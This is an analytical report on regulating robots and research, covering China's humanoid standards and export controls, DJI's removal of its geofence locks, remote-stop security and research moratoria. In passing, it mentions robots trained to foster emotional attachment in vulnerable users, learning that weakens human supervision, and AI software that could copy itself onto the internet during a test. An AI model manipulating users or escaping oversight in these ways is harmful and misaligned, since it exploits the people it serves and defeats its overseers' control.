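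The plan would write into law one of the British EPSRC principles, that makers should not use an illusion of feelings to exploit vulnerable users. Nancy Dai, who studies human-AI interaction at City University of Hong Kong, told reporters that the consent rule was noteworthy because people had rarely faced this issue in everyday use of AI. Head Topics cites researchers and Chinese internet users who think officials may instead be worried that robots will make single life too comfortable while marriage and birth rates are falling. The motive makes little difference to whether a rule works, but it could affect the rule's scope. A rule meant to protect lonely people from manipulation would target what the robot does to keep their attention, but one meant to encourage marriage might limit harmless companionship.

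The robot makers Unitree, AgiBot and UBTech helped draft the standard, according to Head Topics. They know what their machines can do, but they also have an interest in a standard that their current products already meet.

The head of HokMind, a Chinese maker of lifelike humanoids, said the company left flexible sensors out of its robots' skin so that people wouldn't use the robots for sex, 72news.ru reports. Removing a capability is usually a more reliable constraint than restricting it in software. But sensitive skin can help a robot detect that it is gripping someone too hard, so a care robot might be less safe without it.

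The other eight planned standards include mechanical and electrical safety, which may matter more to people nearby if a 66-kilogram humanoid falls. They are part of a much larger programme that the ministry proposed in August, with at least 100 key standards for the humanoid industry by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

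### Export licences for robots with legs

Of China's three measures, only the export controls clearly require a licence. On 30 November 2026 the commerce ministry and the customs agency announced that exporters would need permission to ship certain legged robots abroad from 29 December. According to Global Times, the ministry said these robots have military uses, such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal.

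The thresholds concern performance. Head Topics' *China Tightens Export Controls on Advanced Robots Including Four-Legged Robot Dogs* gives these:

| | Robots with legs | Robots with wheels on their legs |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed | 20 km/h or more | 25 km/h or more |
| Jump | 60 cm or more | 100 cm or more |
| Obstacle climbed | 30 cm or more | 80 cm or more |

Rediff's *China Imposes Export Controls On Walking Robots* (2026) adds that the export-control criteria for legged robots include a range of at least 15 kilometres and a weight of at least 80 kilograms with batteries, or 65 without. The criteria also include the ability to work in extreme heat or cold or to communicate by radio or satellite.

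Reports differ on how these last conditions combine. UNN's *China is introducing export controls on certain robots* (2026) says either the weight or radio communication is enough to require a licence. That seems unlikely, because almost any robot dog with a wireless remote would then need one. Rui Ma, a technology analyst quoted by Head Topics, expects Unitree's many small research models to be unaffected. The weight condition probably applies only in combination with one of the other features, but an exporter would need to check the ministry's notice.

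Two-legged humanoids are generally exempt, unless someone could assemble them into a robot that the controls cover. But the controls also apply to some of the parts and knowledge needed to build a humanoid, including certain powered joints and technology for dexterous hands. UA.News' *China to restrict exports of robots and components from December 29* (2026) reports that the controls also cover operating systems, simulators and AI model-training software for walking robots. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks China wants to allow sales of ordinary robots while keeping control of the most capable ones and of core components.

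Mondaq's *China Imposes Export Controls On Lithium-batteries And Artificial Graphite Anode Materials* describes how such licences work under controls from 2025. A single licence lasts up to a year and covers one export to one end user. A general licence lasts up to three years and covers repeated exports to several end users. Only companies with a good compliance system and a record of past exports can get a general licence. Applicants for either type must describe the product and document its end user and intended use.

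An official therefore examines the buyer more than the robot. If a mine rescue team and a foreign army both ordered the same 90-kilogram robot dog, the ministry might approve the first sale and refuse the second. It could also approve a robot whose legs sometimes kick out without warning, because the application doesn't have to show that the robot is safe to stand beside.

The thresholds cover some robots that would worry a safety authority. At 20 kilometres per hour, the robot dog has about eleven times the kinetic energy it has at 6. But the licence is required only for export, so it doesn't protect someone who encounters the same model in a park in Shenzhen.

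The controls could also make robots more expensive elsewhere. Morgan Stanley researchers estimated that the actuators that move one humanoid's joints cost about $22,000 from China in 2025 and $58,000 from other countries, UA.News reports. Tesla uses many Chinese parts in its Optimus humanoid. A maker that couldn't get Chinese actuators would pay about $36,000 more per robot, and might cut spending on brakes and sensors to offset some of it.

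In July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission banned imports of foreign models of humanoids, four-legged robots and robot vacuum cleaners, citing national security. A foreign maker can't avoid this kind of ban by making its robots physically safer.

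## Keeping a constraint working after sale

An examiner approves a robot as it is on the day of the test. Five years later, a lifting robot in a woman's bedroom may have new software, worn brakes and a weight limit that her grandson has disabled. The maker may also have used a single update to remove the limit from every robot it has sold.

In January 2025 DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the drones flown in the United States, replaced the no-fly zones in most of its drones there with warnings. It didn't need permission, because no American rule had required the zones.

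### When the software changes

An authority that requires fresh approval for important changes has to decide which changes are important. If every change needed a three-month review, a fault the maker found in January would go unfixed in people's homes until April. If the maker decides which changes need review, it has a reason to call its changes minor. It would be better to sort changes by the part of the robot they affect. A new version of the lifting robot's safety controller would always need approval, but a new planner wouldn't, as long as the safety controller still limited what the planner could do.

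The authority could also review an urgent fix after the maker sends it out. This is risky even if the fix only tightens a limit. If the maker lowered the weight limit from 100 kilograms to 80 overnight, a woman who weighed 85 would be stuck in bed the next morning.

Makers can also sign their software by attaching a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The robot then installs only software with a valid code. Signing keeps out software from strangers, but it doesn't protect anyone from the maker's own decisions, such as the update DJI itself issued.

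A robot that keeps learning can change without any update for an authority to review. The maker could have it repeat its approval tests in simulation every night and, if it fails one, return to the last version that passed. That would catch a robot that had stopped recognising feeding tubes, but not one that had learned an unsafe behaviour the tests don't cover.

### Wear, recalls and suspensions

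The usual remedy for wear is inspection. Suppose the robot lifts the woman once a day, and its brakes fall below the standard at some point during the year. A yearly inspection would find the fault about six months later on average, after roughly 180 lifts. The robot could instead test itself each morning by closing its brakes and pushing against them with its motors while its arms are empty. Somebody would still have to check occasionally that the self-test worked.

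Who designs the inspections also matters. *FAA Final Rule Opens New Inspection Options for Single-Engine Turbines* (Comoglio, 2026) describes a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule that takes effect on 11 January 2027. It will let owners of single-engine turbine aeroplanes and drones use inspection programmes designed by the manufacturer or by themselves. An owner knows how heavily the machine is used, but also saves money on every inspection the programme leaves out.

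A recorder can show that a brake slips a little more each month, if somebody reads the data. A recall can then replace the brake, but only in robots whose owners respond.

An authority can also suspend a licence, but the harm this causes depends on how much people rely on the machine. California could suspend Cruise's permits immediately because passengers could take another taxi. If an authority suspended the licence for 100,000 lifting robots, many of their users would have no other way to get out of bed. The authority might have to leave robots in use despite doubts about their safety until enough carers were available, so the maker would have less reason to fear suspension.

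### How a geofence works

A geofence is a virtual boundary, and software either stops a machine from crossing it or warns the user. Fortune (2015) described DJI's version, in which the drone compared its GPS position with a map of no-fly zones, warned the user through an app, and would not enter a restricted zone. Users with verified accounts could unlock some zones for legitimate flights.

The drone has to start braking before it reaches the boundary. In a hypothetical example, it flies at 15 metres per second, takes half a second to react and then slows by 5 metres per second every second. It travels 7.5 metres before braking and 22.5 metres while braking. If its GPS position could be off by 5 metres, it should start reacting at least 35 metres from the boundary.

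Hovering is usually a safe state for a drone, at least until the battery runs low. But if the authorities close the airspace around a drone in flight, hovering keeps it inside the closed area. The designer has to choose whether the drone should then land, perhaps on a road, or fly out by the shortest route.

An outdated map of restricted areas can cause more trouble than poor navigation. A drone that hasn't downloaded a temporary restriction over a wildfire can fly into it, however accurate its GPS. Even when DJI enforced its zones, some drones flew inside them. AOPA, an American association of aircraft owners and pilots, reported that researchers had detected several drones within a nautical mile of Daytona Beach's airport. Some were in a zone that DJI would unlock only for users who could document FAA authorisation. The researchers couldn't tell whether those pilots had permission or had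 got around the lock.

### What drone law requires

The European Union sorts smaller drones into classes, mainly by weight. Most classes require remote identification and "geo-awareness", meaning the drone holds a map of restricted zones and warns its pilot about them, but doesn't have to stop at the boundary. The rules are stricter about height. A drone in the lightest class must be unable to climb more than 120 metres above its take-off point. Height is easier to limit because the drone can measure it without a map, and few hobbyists have a lawful reason to fly higher.

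Hunterbrook's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* reports that the FAA confirmed it doesn't require geofencing. The FAA does require Remote ID, a kind of digital licence plate. During a flight, the drone broadcasts an identifier, its position, height and speed, and the location of its controller or take-off point. A pilot can buy a drone with Remote ID built in, add a module to an older one, or fly without it in an area the FAA has recognised for such flights.

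Like China's identity codes for humanoids, Remote ID helps the authorities trace a machine but doesn't limit what it does. *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis (A11L.UAS.91)* (2025), a study by ASSURE, a university alliance that works for the FAA, shows that this tracing is incomplete. Sensors can pick up the signal from about 10 miles away at most, and no national network combines what they detect. In April 2025, only 50% of commercial registrations and 31% of recreational ones included Remote ID equipment. Most flights last less than 35 minutes, so a pilot may have left before the police arrive.

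The United States is also preparing Part 108, a rule for drones that fly beyond their pilots' sight. Ray's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026) reports that the August 2025 proposal would replace case-by-case exemptions with general standards. Operators would need certification, and their drones would need Remote ID and a way to detect and avoid other aircraft.

The drones would usually have right of way over crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position. The exceptions include busy airspace around larger airports, airspace over the most crowded areas, and aircraft taking off or landing. Elsewhere, the pilot of an old aeroplane without a transmitter would have to give way to a drone that might be too small to see. The FAA reopened the proposal for comment on this point in January 2026.

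The FAA must by law issue the final rule by 7 December 2026, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. A White House office began reviewing it in July and had not finished by 3 December. For now, the United States has a detailed proposal for these flights but no general rule in force.

### Why DJI unlocked its no-fly zones

DJI updated its flight apps on 13 January 2025. Areas where its drones would not fly became "Enhanced Warning Zones", where the app alerts the pilot and lets them decide whether to fly. DJI had begun making the same change in Britain and parts of the European Union a year earlier.

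DJI gave several reasons. Regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight, and in more than ten years they had never required geofencing. DJI's zones also didn't always match the FAA's, which confused pilots. And the locks caused delays, because pilots with instant approval from the FAA's automated system still had to apply to DJI and wait for an employee to review the request. Adam Welsh, DJI's head of global policy, told DroneXL (2025) that about half of America's urban areas lie in controlled airspace, so even a roof inspection could need both approvals.

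The delay, especially for rescue crews, is a good reason to change the locks but not much of a reason to remove them. The FAA's system already issues approvals automatically, so in principle it could send a signed approval that unlocked the drone for that place and time. The pilot would then need only one approval, and a drone without one would still be locked out.

Welsh also pointed out that a Cessna doesn't prevent its pilot from entering restricted airspace. But a Cessna pilot has had many hours of training, while a recreational drone pilot may have taken only a short online safety test. According to Newsday, the people responsible for incidents reported around a Long Island airport in 2025 included estate agents' photographers and hobbyists. A lock is probably most useful against people like these, who may not know or care where the boundary is but wouldn't go to much trouble to defeat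 the lock.

DJI described its system as always having been "an educational - not an enforcement - tool". That is hard to reconcile with its 2015 announcement that its drones would not enter or take off in sensitive locations by default. DJI also said there was no evidence that the European change had increased risk, but it gave no figures.

Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones in restricted areas* reports that Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, publicly criticised the decision. AOPA noted that the announcement came ten days after the Department of Commerce took a step towards banning DJI's drones, which made some people suspicious. DJI denied any political motive. In The Watch's *Drones pose increasing risk to airliners near major U.S. airports*, experts suggested that the FAA consider requiring every manufacturer to install geofencing.

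DJI's motive matters less than its freedom to make the change for any reason. If a licence had required the locks, DJI would have had to persuade the FAA before removing them. DroneXL (2026) reports that in December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission stopped giving equipment authorisations to new foreign-made drones, including DJI's. But barring new models doesn't restore the locks on drones people already own.

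### What the incident data show

The FAA publishes reports of drone sightings near airports. The Debrief gives the figures for the first quarters of 2024 and 2025, and Magill (2026), in *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter*, gives the later ones:

| Quarter | Reported sightings |
|---|---|
| January–March 2024 | 327 |
| January–March 2025 | 411 |
| April–June 2025 | 617 |
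| July–September 2025 | 532 |
| October–December 2025 | 304 |
| January–March 2026 | 320 |
| April–June 2026 | 601 |

Sightings rose by 26% in the quarter when DJI made the change, compared with a year earlier. An industry witness cited this rise in testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives (2025), calling all 411 reports "illegal drone incursions". A year later, however, the figure was slightly below its 2024 level. Sightings then nearly doubled in the spring of 2026, but they usually rise in warm weather, and there were slightly more in the spring of 2025.

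The rise in early 2025 also followed public alarm about mysterious drones over New Jersey, which probably led more people to watch the sky and report what they saw. These figures therefore don't show a lasting increase after DJI's change.

They don't show that the change was harmless either. FAA's *Drone Sightings Near Airports* explains that the reports come from pilots, members of the public and the police. Some reports are wrong. In June 2026, an airliner's crew reported a possible drone near Newark, but investigators found no evidence of an unauthorised drone. Another pilot reported hitting a drone near Kennedy airport that month, but investigators found no evidence of a collision. Even when there is a drone, a pilot who glimpses it at 200 miles per hour can't tell whether DJI made it or whether the old system would have blocked the flight.

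Reports of near misses have similar problems. An Associated Press analysis in The Independent found that drones accounted for nearly two-thirds of reported near midair collisions involving airliners at the 30 busiest American airports in 2024. DJI's locks were still on then, so they didn't prevent every dangerous flight. NASA warns that the voluntary reports of aviation incidents it collects aren't a random sample, so a rise could mean more incidents or just more reporting.

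The wildfire figures are also hard to interpret. The U.S. Forest Service counted 218 drone sightings over active wildfires in 2025, but 184 were at two Los Angeles fires that were already burning when DJI removed its locks. A DJI drone hit a firefighting plane there on 9 January, four days before the change. AOPA thought geofencing might have made no difference, because the plane appeared to have stayed outside the restricted zones.

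Remote ID sensors could provide better evidence because they record each drone's model and position. ASSURE's researchers predicted that removing the locks would increase flights into protected areas, but their data ended in November 2024. ASSURE's *Analyze Drone Traffic (A83_A11L.UAS.122)* summarises a second study, which runs to December 2025. That study found that DJI made more than 96% of the drones detected and that 58% of operations exceeded the altitude limits on the FAA's maps, according to Unmanned Airspace's *DJI drones account for more than 96% of US operations*. Some of those pilots may have had separate permission. Neither study settles whether removing the locks increased flights into protected areas, because neither compares the same formerly locked zones before and after the change.

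Older evidence suggests that warnings are less effective than locks. AVweb reported on an Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University study that compared drone flights with DJI-style zones. Zones that only warned pilots, or that pilots could easily override, didn't seem to deter them much. This makes ASSURE's prediction plausible, though it is little evidence of how many collisions would follow.

### The seat-belt interlock, and what people will tolerate

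A legal requirement doesn't guarantee that a constraint will last. Most American cars of the 1974 model year had an interlock that stopped the engine from starting until the people in the front seats fastened their belts. A bag of shopping on the passenger seat could keep the car from starting, and many drivers hated the interlock. Some buckled the belt permanently and sat on it, while others had the wiring disconnected.

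In October 1974 Congress barred the regulator from requiring seat belt interlocks, even though seat belts save lives and the device usually did what its designers intended. The clumsy first attempt did lasting damage because the ban also covered improved versions.

People accept other interlocks without complaint. A microwave oven switches off when someone opens the door, and hardly anyone tries to defeat the switch because they have no reason to run the oven with the door open. The seat-belt interlock got in the way on every trip, even when the driver was only moving the car a few metres up the drive. DJI's locks fell between the two. They seldom affected a hobbyist in the countryside, but a roof inspector in a city might have faced them every week.

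How often a constraint blocks something the user is entitled to do therefore matters a great deal. If the lifting robot wrongly refuses one lift in 50, the woman will be stuck about every seven weeks, compared with about once every three years if it wrongly refuses one in 1,000.

A quick, lawful way to override a false refusal also helps. If a sensor wrongly detects a tube, the daughter could look for herself and then hold down a button that allows one slow lift. The robot would record the override and restore the constraint afterwards. If she would otherwise have to wait two days for a technician, she may well follow a video on how to cut a wire, which would leave the robot with no tube protection at all.

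### Who else could use a remote stop

An authority that discovers a dangerous fault may want to halt every affected robot at once. To allow this, the robots need a channel for receiving stop commands, and an attacker who gains control of that channel can halt them too. Stopping thousands of robotaxis in traffic could block ambulances across a city, and stopping the lifting robots at eight in the morning could leave thousands of people hanging in the air.

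Robots can check that a stop command carries a valid signature, as they do with software. Each command should also have a serial number, or an attacker could record a genuine command and send it again later. These checks still depend on keeping the signing key secret. If both the maker and the authority must sign, an attacker has to steal two keys, but a maker who disagrees with the authority can delay a stop unless a court or another third party can sign in the maker's place.

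If a robot stops whenever it loses its signal, as the humanoid in the Siemens trials did, an attacker may not need a key to stop it, because jamming the radio would be enough. A robot that keeps running when it loses its signal is harder to attack this way, but the authority can't stop it while someone is jamming the channel. The FAA has been testing jamming as a way to force unauthorised drones near airports to land, according to The Watch.

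The designer can limit the damage from a false command by restricting what the command does. The lifting robot could respond to a remote stop by finishing the current lift and not starting another, so that even a false command wouldn't make it drop anyone. The command shouldn't let the sender steer the arms or change the software.

The system could also stop the robots in batches. With 100,000 robots and a limit of 1,000 a minute, an attack noticed after ten minutes would have stopped 10,000 of them. An attacker could skip a delay at the control centre, so each robot would have to enforce the limit itself, for example by waiting a random time of up to 100 minutes. But a genuine stop would then take 100 minutes to reach the whole fleet, which is too slow if the arms are about to let go. For a fault that urgent, the robot needs a brake that works without a message.

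## Restrictions on lines of research

Most of the rules described so far apply to robots that have already been designed, but a government can also act earlier by restricting the research that would make them possible.

Suppose a university team wants to teach robot arms to hold a struggling person still. The technique could keep a confused patient from falling when he tries to climb out of a robot that is lifting him into a chair, but it could also let a police robot pin a protester to the ground. A ban on the research would prevent both uses, whereas under product licensing the team could finish its work and a regulator could then approve the care robot and refuse the police robot.

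### Six forms of restriction

| Form | Who can impose it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary moratorium | The researchers themselves | They agree to resume, or some of them break ranks |
| Funding bar | Whoever pays for the research | The funder changes its policy |
| Legal ban | A legislature, or countries that join a treaty | The law expires, or the legislature repeals it |
| Permit for each project | An authority or ethics committee | The project gets its permit, or the legislature or funder drops the requirement |
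| Boycott | Other researchers, staff or customers | The target gives way, or the boycotters give up |
| Export control on knowledge | A government | The government lifts the control, or the knowledge becomes public |

A voluntary moratorium can cover many countries at once because it needs no law, but nobody can punish a team that ignores it. A funding ban is quick to impose, but a team with a private sponsor can carry on. A legal ban applies to both of these teams, but it usually takes longer to pass and to repeal.

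Permits are the most precise form of restriction, because an official can treat two projects on the same topic differently. The official might approve the team's experiments if the robot arms were too weak to hold an adult down. The ethics approval in the European Parliament's proposed licence for designers would have been such a permit.

An export control on knowledge can stop a research team from emailing its software to a colleague abroad. China's new controls on legged robots may do this. Such controls fail once the knowledge is public. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption software but not of printed books, so supporters of an encryption program called PGP printed its code as a book, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the program. The United States relaxed most of these restrictions in 2000.

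### The recombinant DNA pause

The best-known voluntary moratorium concerned recombinant DNA, which scientists make by combining genetic material from two sources. In April 1974 the American biochemist Paul Berg met a small group of colleagues, who worried that a new organism might escape from a laboratory and cause disease. Their open letter, published on 26 July, asked researchers to pause until an international conference could assess the hazards. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls this pause the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed it.

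According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, the pause covered only experiments with animal tumour viruses and those that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Most other molecular biologists could carry on as before.

In February 1975 about 150 scientists, along with several lawyers, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the risk. These precautions were physical, such as sealed cabinets, or biological, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A weakened bacterium is much like a robot with a built-in constraint, since it remains safe even if a technician spills it.

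The conference led the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, to issue guidelines in 1976, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia. NIH relaxed them over the following years as the experiments proved less dangerous than many had feared. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy that would cover all biological hazards and reduce paperwork for low-risk research.

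The pause worked under favourable conditions. Few laboratories had the skills to do the experiments, and their leaders mostly knew one another. They gave up only certain experiments for about seven months, and a conference was already planned to decide what came next. A pause on robot learning would be much harder to organise, because thousands of students and companies can train a robot arm.

### Funding bars on risky virus research

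Gain-of-function research alters a virus or other disease agent in ways that can make it more harmful or more contagious. Scientists do this partly to predict how a virus might evolve and to prepare vaccines, but an altered virus could also escape and start a pandemic.

On 17 October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for some gain-of-function research. The pause covered projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more contagious among them through the air (NIH, *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, 2017). It initially affected 18 projects, 7 of which later received exemptions (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

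The pause ended on 19 December 2017, after more than three years, when the health department adopted a system for reviewing risky projects before funding them. This replaced the funding bar with something close to a permit for each project. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that NIH's director, Francis Collins, said this was no great change, because the agency had continued to assess and fund some of these experiments during the pause. Congress's auditors at the GAO later found that the department didn't always share key information about its reviews with the public, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell how strict the reviews are.

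A second funding pause began in May 2025. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, an executive order signed on 5 May, called for suspending federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" and for a new policy within 120 days. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), universities had prepared for a stricter review system that was due to take effect on 6 May.

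The new policy took 441 days. The US government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July 2026, permanently denies federal money to research that meets two conditions. It must aim at, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making a disease agent easier to spread or harder to treat. It must also be capable of causing serious harm to society. A project near the boundary goes through several steps:

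1. The lead researcher states in writing whether the project could meet the definition.
2. If it could, the researcher and a committee at the university assess the risks and benefits and plan how to prevent dangerous results.
3. A single national review body recommends whether to fund the project, normally within 90 days.
4. If the work later appears to meet the definition, the researcher stops at once and reports it within 24 hours.

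Universities and researchers that break the rules can lose their current funding and be barred from further funding for up to five years. The review body may also audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project carries no such risk, so a false statement would have at least a three in four chance of escaping the audit each year.

The definition is hard to apply because it depends on results the researcher doesn't have yet. The policy counts a result as possible if experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", but two experts could easily disagree about what is trivial. A rule against research that might produce a deceptive robot would have the same problem.

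The policy also binds only institutions that receive federal funding. It encourages others to follow it, but the government acknowledges that stopping all such work would take a new law. Purely computational research is generally still allowed, even research to design a new disease agent.

The American Society for Microbiology said the policy would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, wanted the government to pay for safer laboratories and training instead, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomed the ban, which he said would cover the experiments that adapted bird flu to spread between mammals. He also liked the separate review for doubtful cases, because no list could anticipate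 everything biologists might try.

The review matters most to researchers whose work turns out to be harmless. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept every project flagged as potentially dangerous on hold until the agencies issued guidance, due in mid-November, and set up the review body. A project stopped in mid-2025 could therefore wait well over a year for a decision on whether it was dangerous.

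### Britain's 14-day limit

Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 bans research on human embryos unless a national authority has licensed the specific project. The authority must be satisfied that the project needs embryos and serves a purpose listed in law, such as learning more about miscarriage.

No licence can allow a scientist to keep an embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days, or past the appearance of the primitive streak if that comes sooner. The primitive streak is a band of cells that marks where the body's main axis will form. Breaking this limit is punishable by up to ten years in prison.

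A committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed the 14-day limit on embryo research in 1984. It was a compromise between people who thought embryos deserved full protection and people who wanted the medical benefits of research. Neither side had to accept the other's moral view, and an inspector could enforce the rule by checking dates in a laboratory's records.

For many years the limit had little effect on research, because scientists couldn't keep embryos alive in a dish for nearly that long. In 2016 teams in Britain and the United States kept them alive for 12 to 13 days and then stopped. The limit now prevented experiments that scientists were able to do, and pressure to change it grew. In 2024 the British authority recommended a 28-day limit, which would need an Act of Parliament.

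A similar rule could apply to the experiments with robot arms. An authority could license each study with volunteers and set an absolute limit on how hard and how long the arms may grip a volunteer. The British case suggests that such a limit is easiest to agree on before anyone wants to exceed it.

### The KAIST boycott

In February 2018 KAIST, a leading South Korean university, opened a research centre for military AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems. On 4 April more than 50 researchers from about 30 countries, led by the Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh, announced a boycott. They said they would not visit KAIST, host its visitors or join its projects until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control.

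KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, quickly said that the university did not intend to develop such weapons and would not do research "counter to human dignity". Walsh called off the boycott on 9 April, five days after it began.

The boycott was quick and required few resources, and it put pressure on a university that no foreign government could regulate. But the boycotters won only a promise. The centre stayed open, and they gained no right to inspect it. They also had little power over Hanwha, because an arms company depends much less than a university on visiting academics. If Hanwha had hired its own engineers to do the same work, the boycott would not have affected them.

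### Treaty talks on autonomous weapons

Countries have discussed a wider restriction, on autonomous weapons, for more than ten years. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. The person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Existing laws of war apply to these weapons, but no treaty deals with them specifically.

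The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 member countries make decisions by consensus. Its review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed negotiations on a binding agreement. About 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

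The conference agreed to spend two years drafting an international text. Its president, Julien Thöni, said the countries will decide at the end whether the text is binding, non-binding or a mixture, according to Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*. This is some progress, because the countries had previously agreed only on elements that a text might contain. But any one of them can still block a binding result in 2028.

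The International Committee of the Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and limits on developing and using the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). In October, 163 countries had voted in a UN General Assembly committee to support negotiating an agreement, but a General Assembly vote can't force the countries that make the most advanced weapons to join a treaty.

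Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons could negotiate a treaty outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Talks under that convention failed to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1996, so a group of countries led by Canada completed a separate treaty the following year. Most countries have joined it, but the United States, Russia and China have not. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would probably discourage some companies and banks from developing or financing them, but it would leave out several of the countries most likely to build them.

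Even a binding treaty might not restrict research. The convention's 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons bans their use and transfer, but it doesn't ban research on lasers. A treaty modelled on it would leave the university team free to study how robot arms can hold a struggling person. The Red Cross's proposal would go further because it covers development, but somebody would have to decide when a study of gripping became the development of a weapon.

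### Artificial suffering and superintelligence

In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that "directly aims at or knowingly risks" creating consciousness in artificial systems. The ban is meant to protect machines rather than people.

He argued that a system can suffer if it meets four conditions. It must be conscious and have a conscious model of itself, some of its states must feel bad, and it must experience those states as its own without being able to step back from them. Nobody knows how to build such a system deliberately or how to rule one out. Software is also easy to copy, so if the lifting robot's controller could suffer, a maker that had sold 100,000 of the robots might create 100,000 sufferers with one update.

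This gives a reason to act before the first such machine exists, but the ban would be very hard to enforce because there is no accepted test for consciousness in a machine, whereas an inspector can count the days since an embryo's fertilisation. The word "knowingly" could also give laboratories a reason not to ask whether their robots might be conscious. A broad ban could stop some of the experiments needed to develop a test. Metzinger expected researchers to refine the moratorium as they learned more, and thought it might end before 2050 or continue after it.

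The *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would greatly outperform all humans at almost every mental task, because of the danger to people. Development would have to wait until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, organised the statement, and prominent AI researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

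The signatories asked for a legal ban, which they can't impose themselves because it would need legislation in many countries. They also didn't name anyone to decide when scientists had reached a consensus, whereas Berg's group had planned a conference to make that decision. Without such a conference, a company could announce that scientists had reached a consensus while its critics disagreed.

A second difficulty is that superintelligence might come from making existing models larger or better at research, rather than being developed as a separate product from the start. A government would therefore need a measurable limit, such as a cap on the computing power used for training. This would be as easy to check as the 14-day rule, but the connection between computing power and danger is much less certain.

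### China's research guidelines and Europe's exemption

China has put conditions on robot research rather than stopping it. On 30 November 2026, its science ministry issued ethical guidelines for research on all intelligent robots, including humanoids, according to VietnamPlus' *Trung Quốc ban hành quy tắc đạo đức về phát triển robot*.

Global Times' *China issues ethical guidelines for intelligent robot R&D to promote responsible innovation* lists the guidelines' main requirements. Projects must undergo ethical review where applicable, and people must always be able to stop the robot. Researchers working on robots for children, elderly people or people with disabilities must assess the particular risks to those groups. Developers of robots that keep learning must check whether the learning weakens human supervision and set points at which a person has to confirm an action.

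The guidelines also forbid developers from training a robot with the goal of longer use or stronger emotional attachment. This is a good reason to regulate at the research stage, because an ethics reviewer could look for that goal in the training plan, while an examiner of the finished robot would have to infer it from hundreds of conversations.

The guidelines would be weak without enforcement, and the published accounts don't describe a penalty for ignoring them. But according to Head Topics, the planned ethics standard for humanoids repeats some of the same ideas. If that standard becomes mandatory, a company that ignored the guidelines during development might have to retrain its robot before selling it.

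The European Union's AI Act does nearly the opposite. It exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a product goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The university team could train its robot arms on dummies in the laboratory without complying with the Act. The exemption would end if a company sold the software, or if the team tried it on patients in an ordinary hospital ward.

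Regulating robots only once people could encounter them leaves researchers free to find out what robots can do. This approach relies on laboratory experiments being harmless to outsiders, which is usually true of a robot arm behind a fence but less true of software that could copy itself onto the internet during a test. Other laws still apply in the laboratory, including those on workplace safety and experiments with human volunteers.

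### Does restricting research do more harm than good?

Scientists often object that a government shouldn't decide what people may try to find out. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects scientific research, and officials can't easily predict which experiments will matter. The British embryo rules suggest that a restriction can also protect scientists, because a licence gives them clear permission to do controversial work. In 2016, the British authority licensed a London laboratory to edit the genes of human embryos for research.

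Since 1996 the US Congress has barred federal funding for research that destroys embryos, but no federal law stops a company from paying for it. American rules are therefore looser than Britain's for privately funded scientists and stricter for those who rely on federal grants, who cannot do this research at all. A funding ban is a poor way to prevent dangerous experiments because it exempts anyone with a private sponsor.

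The exemption also encourages research to move. In 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells. In 2004 California voters approved $3 billion in state money for stem cell research. The federal limit probably delayed some projects, but it gave other funders a reason to take over.

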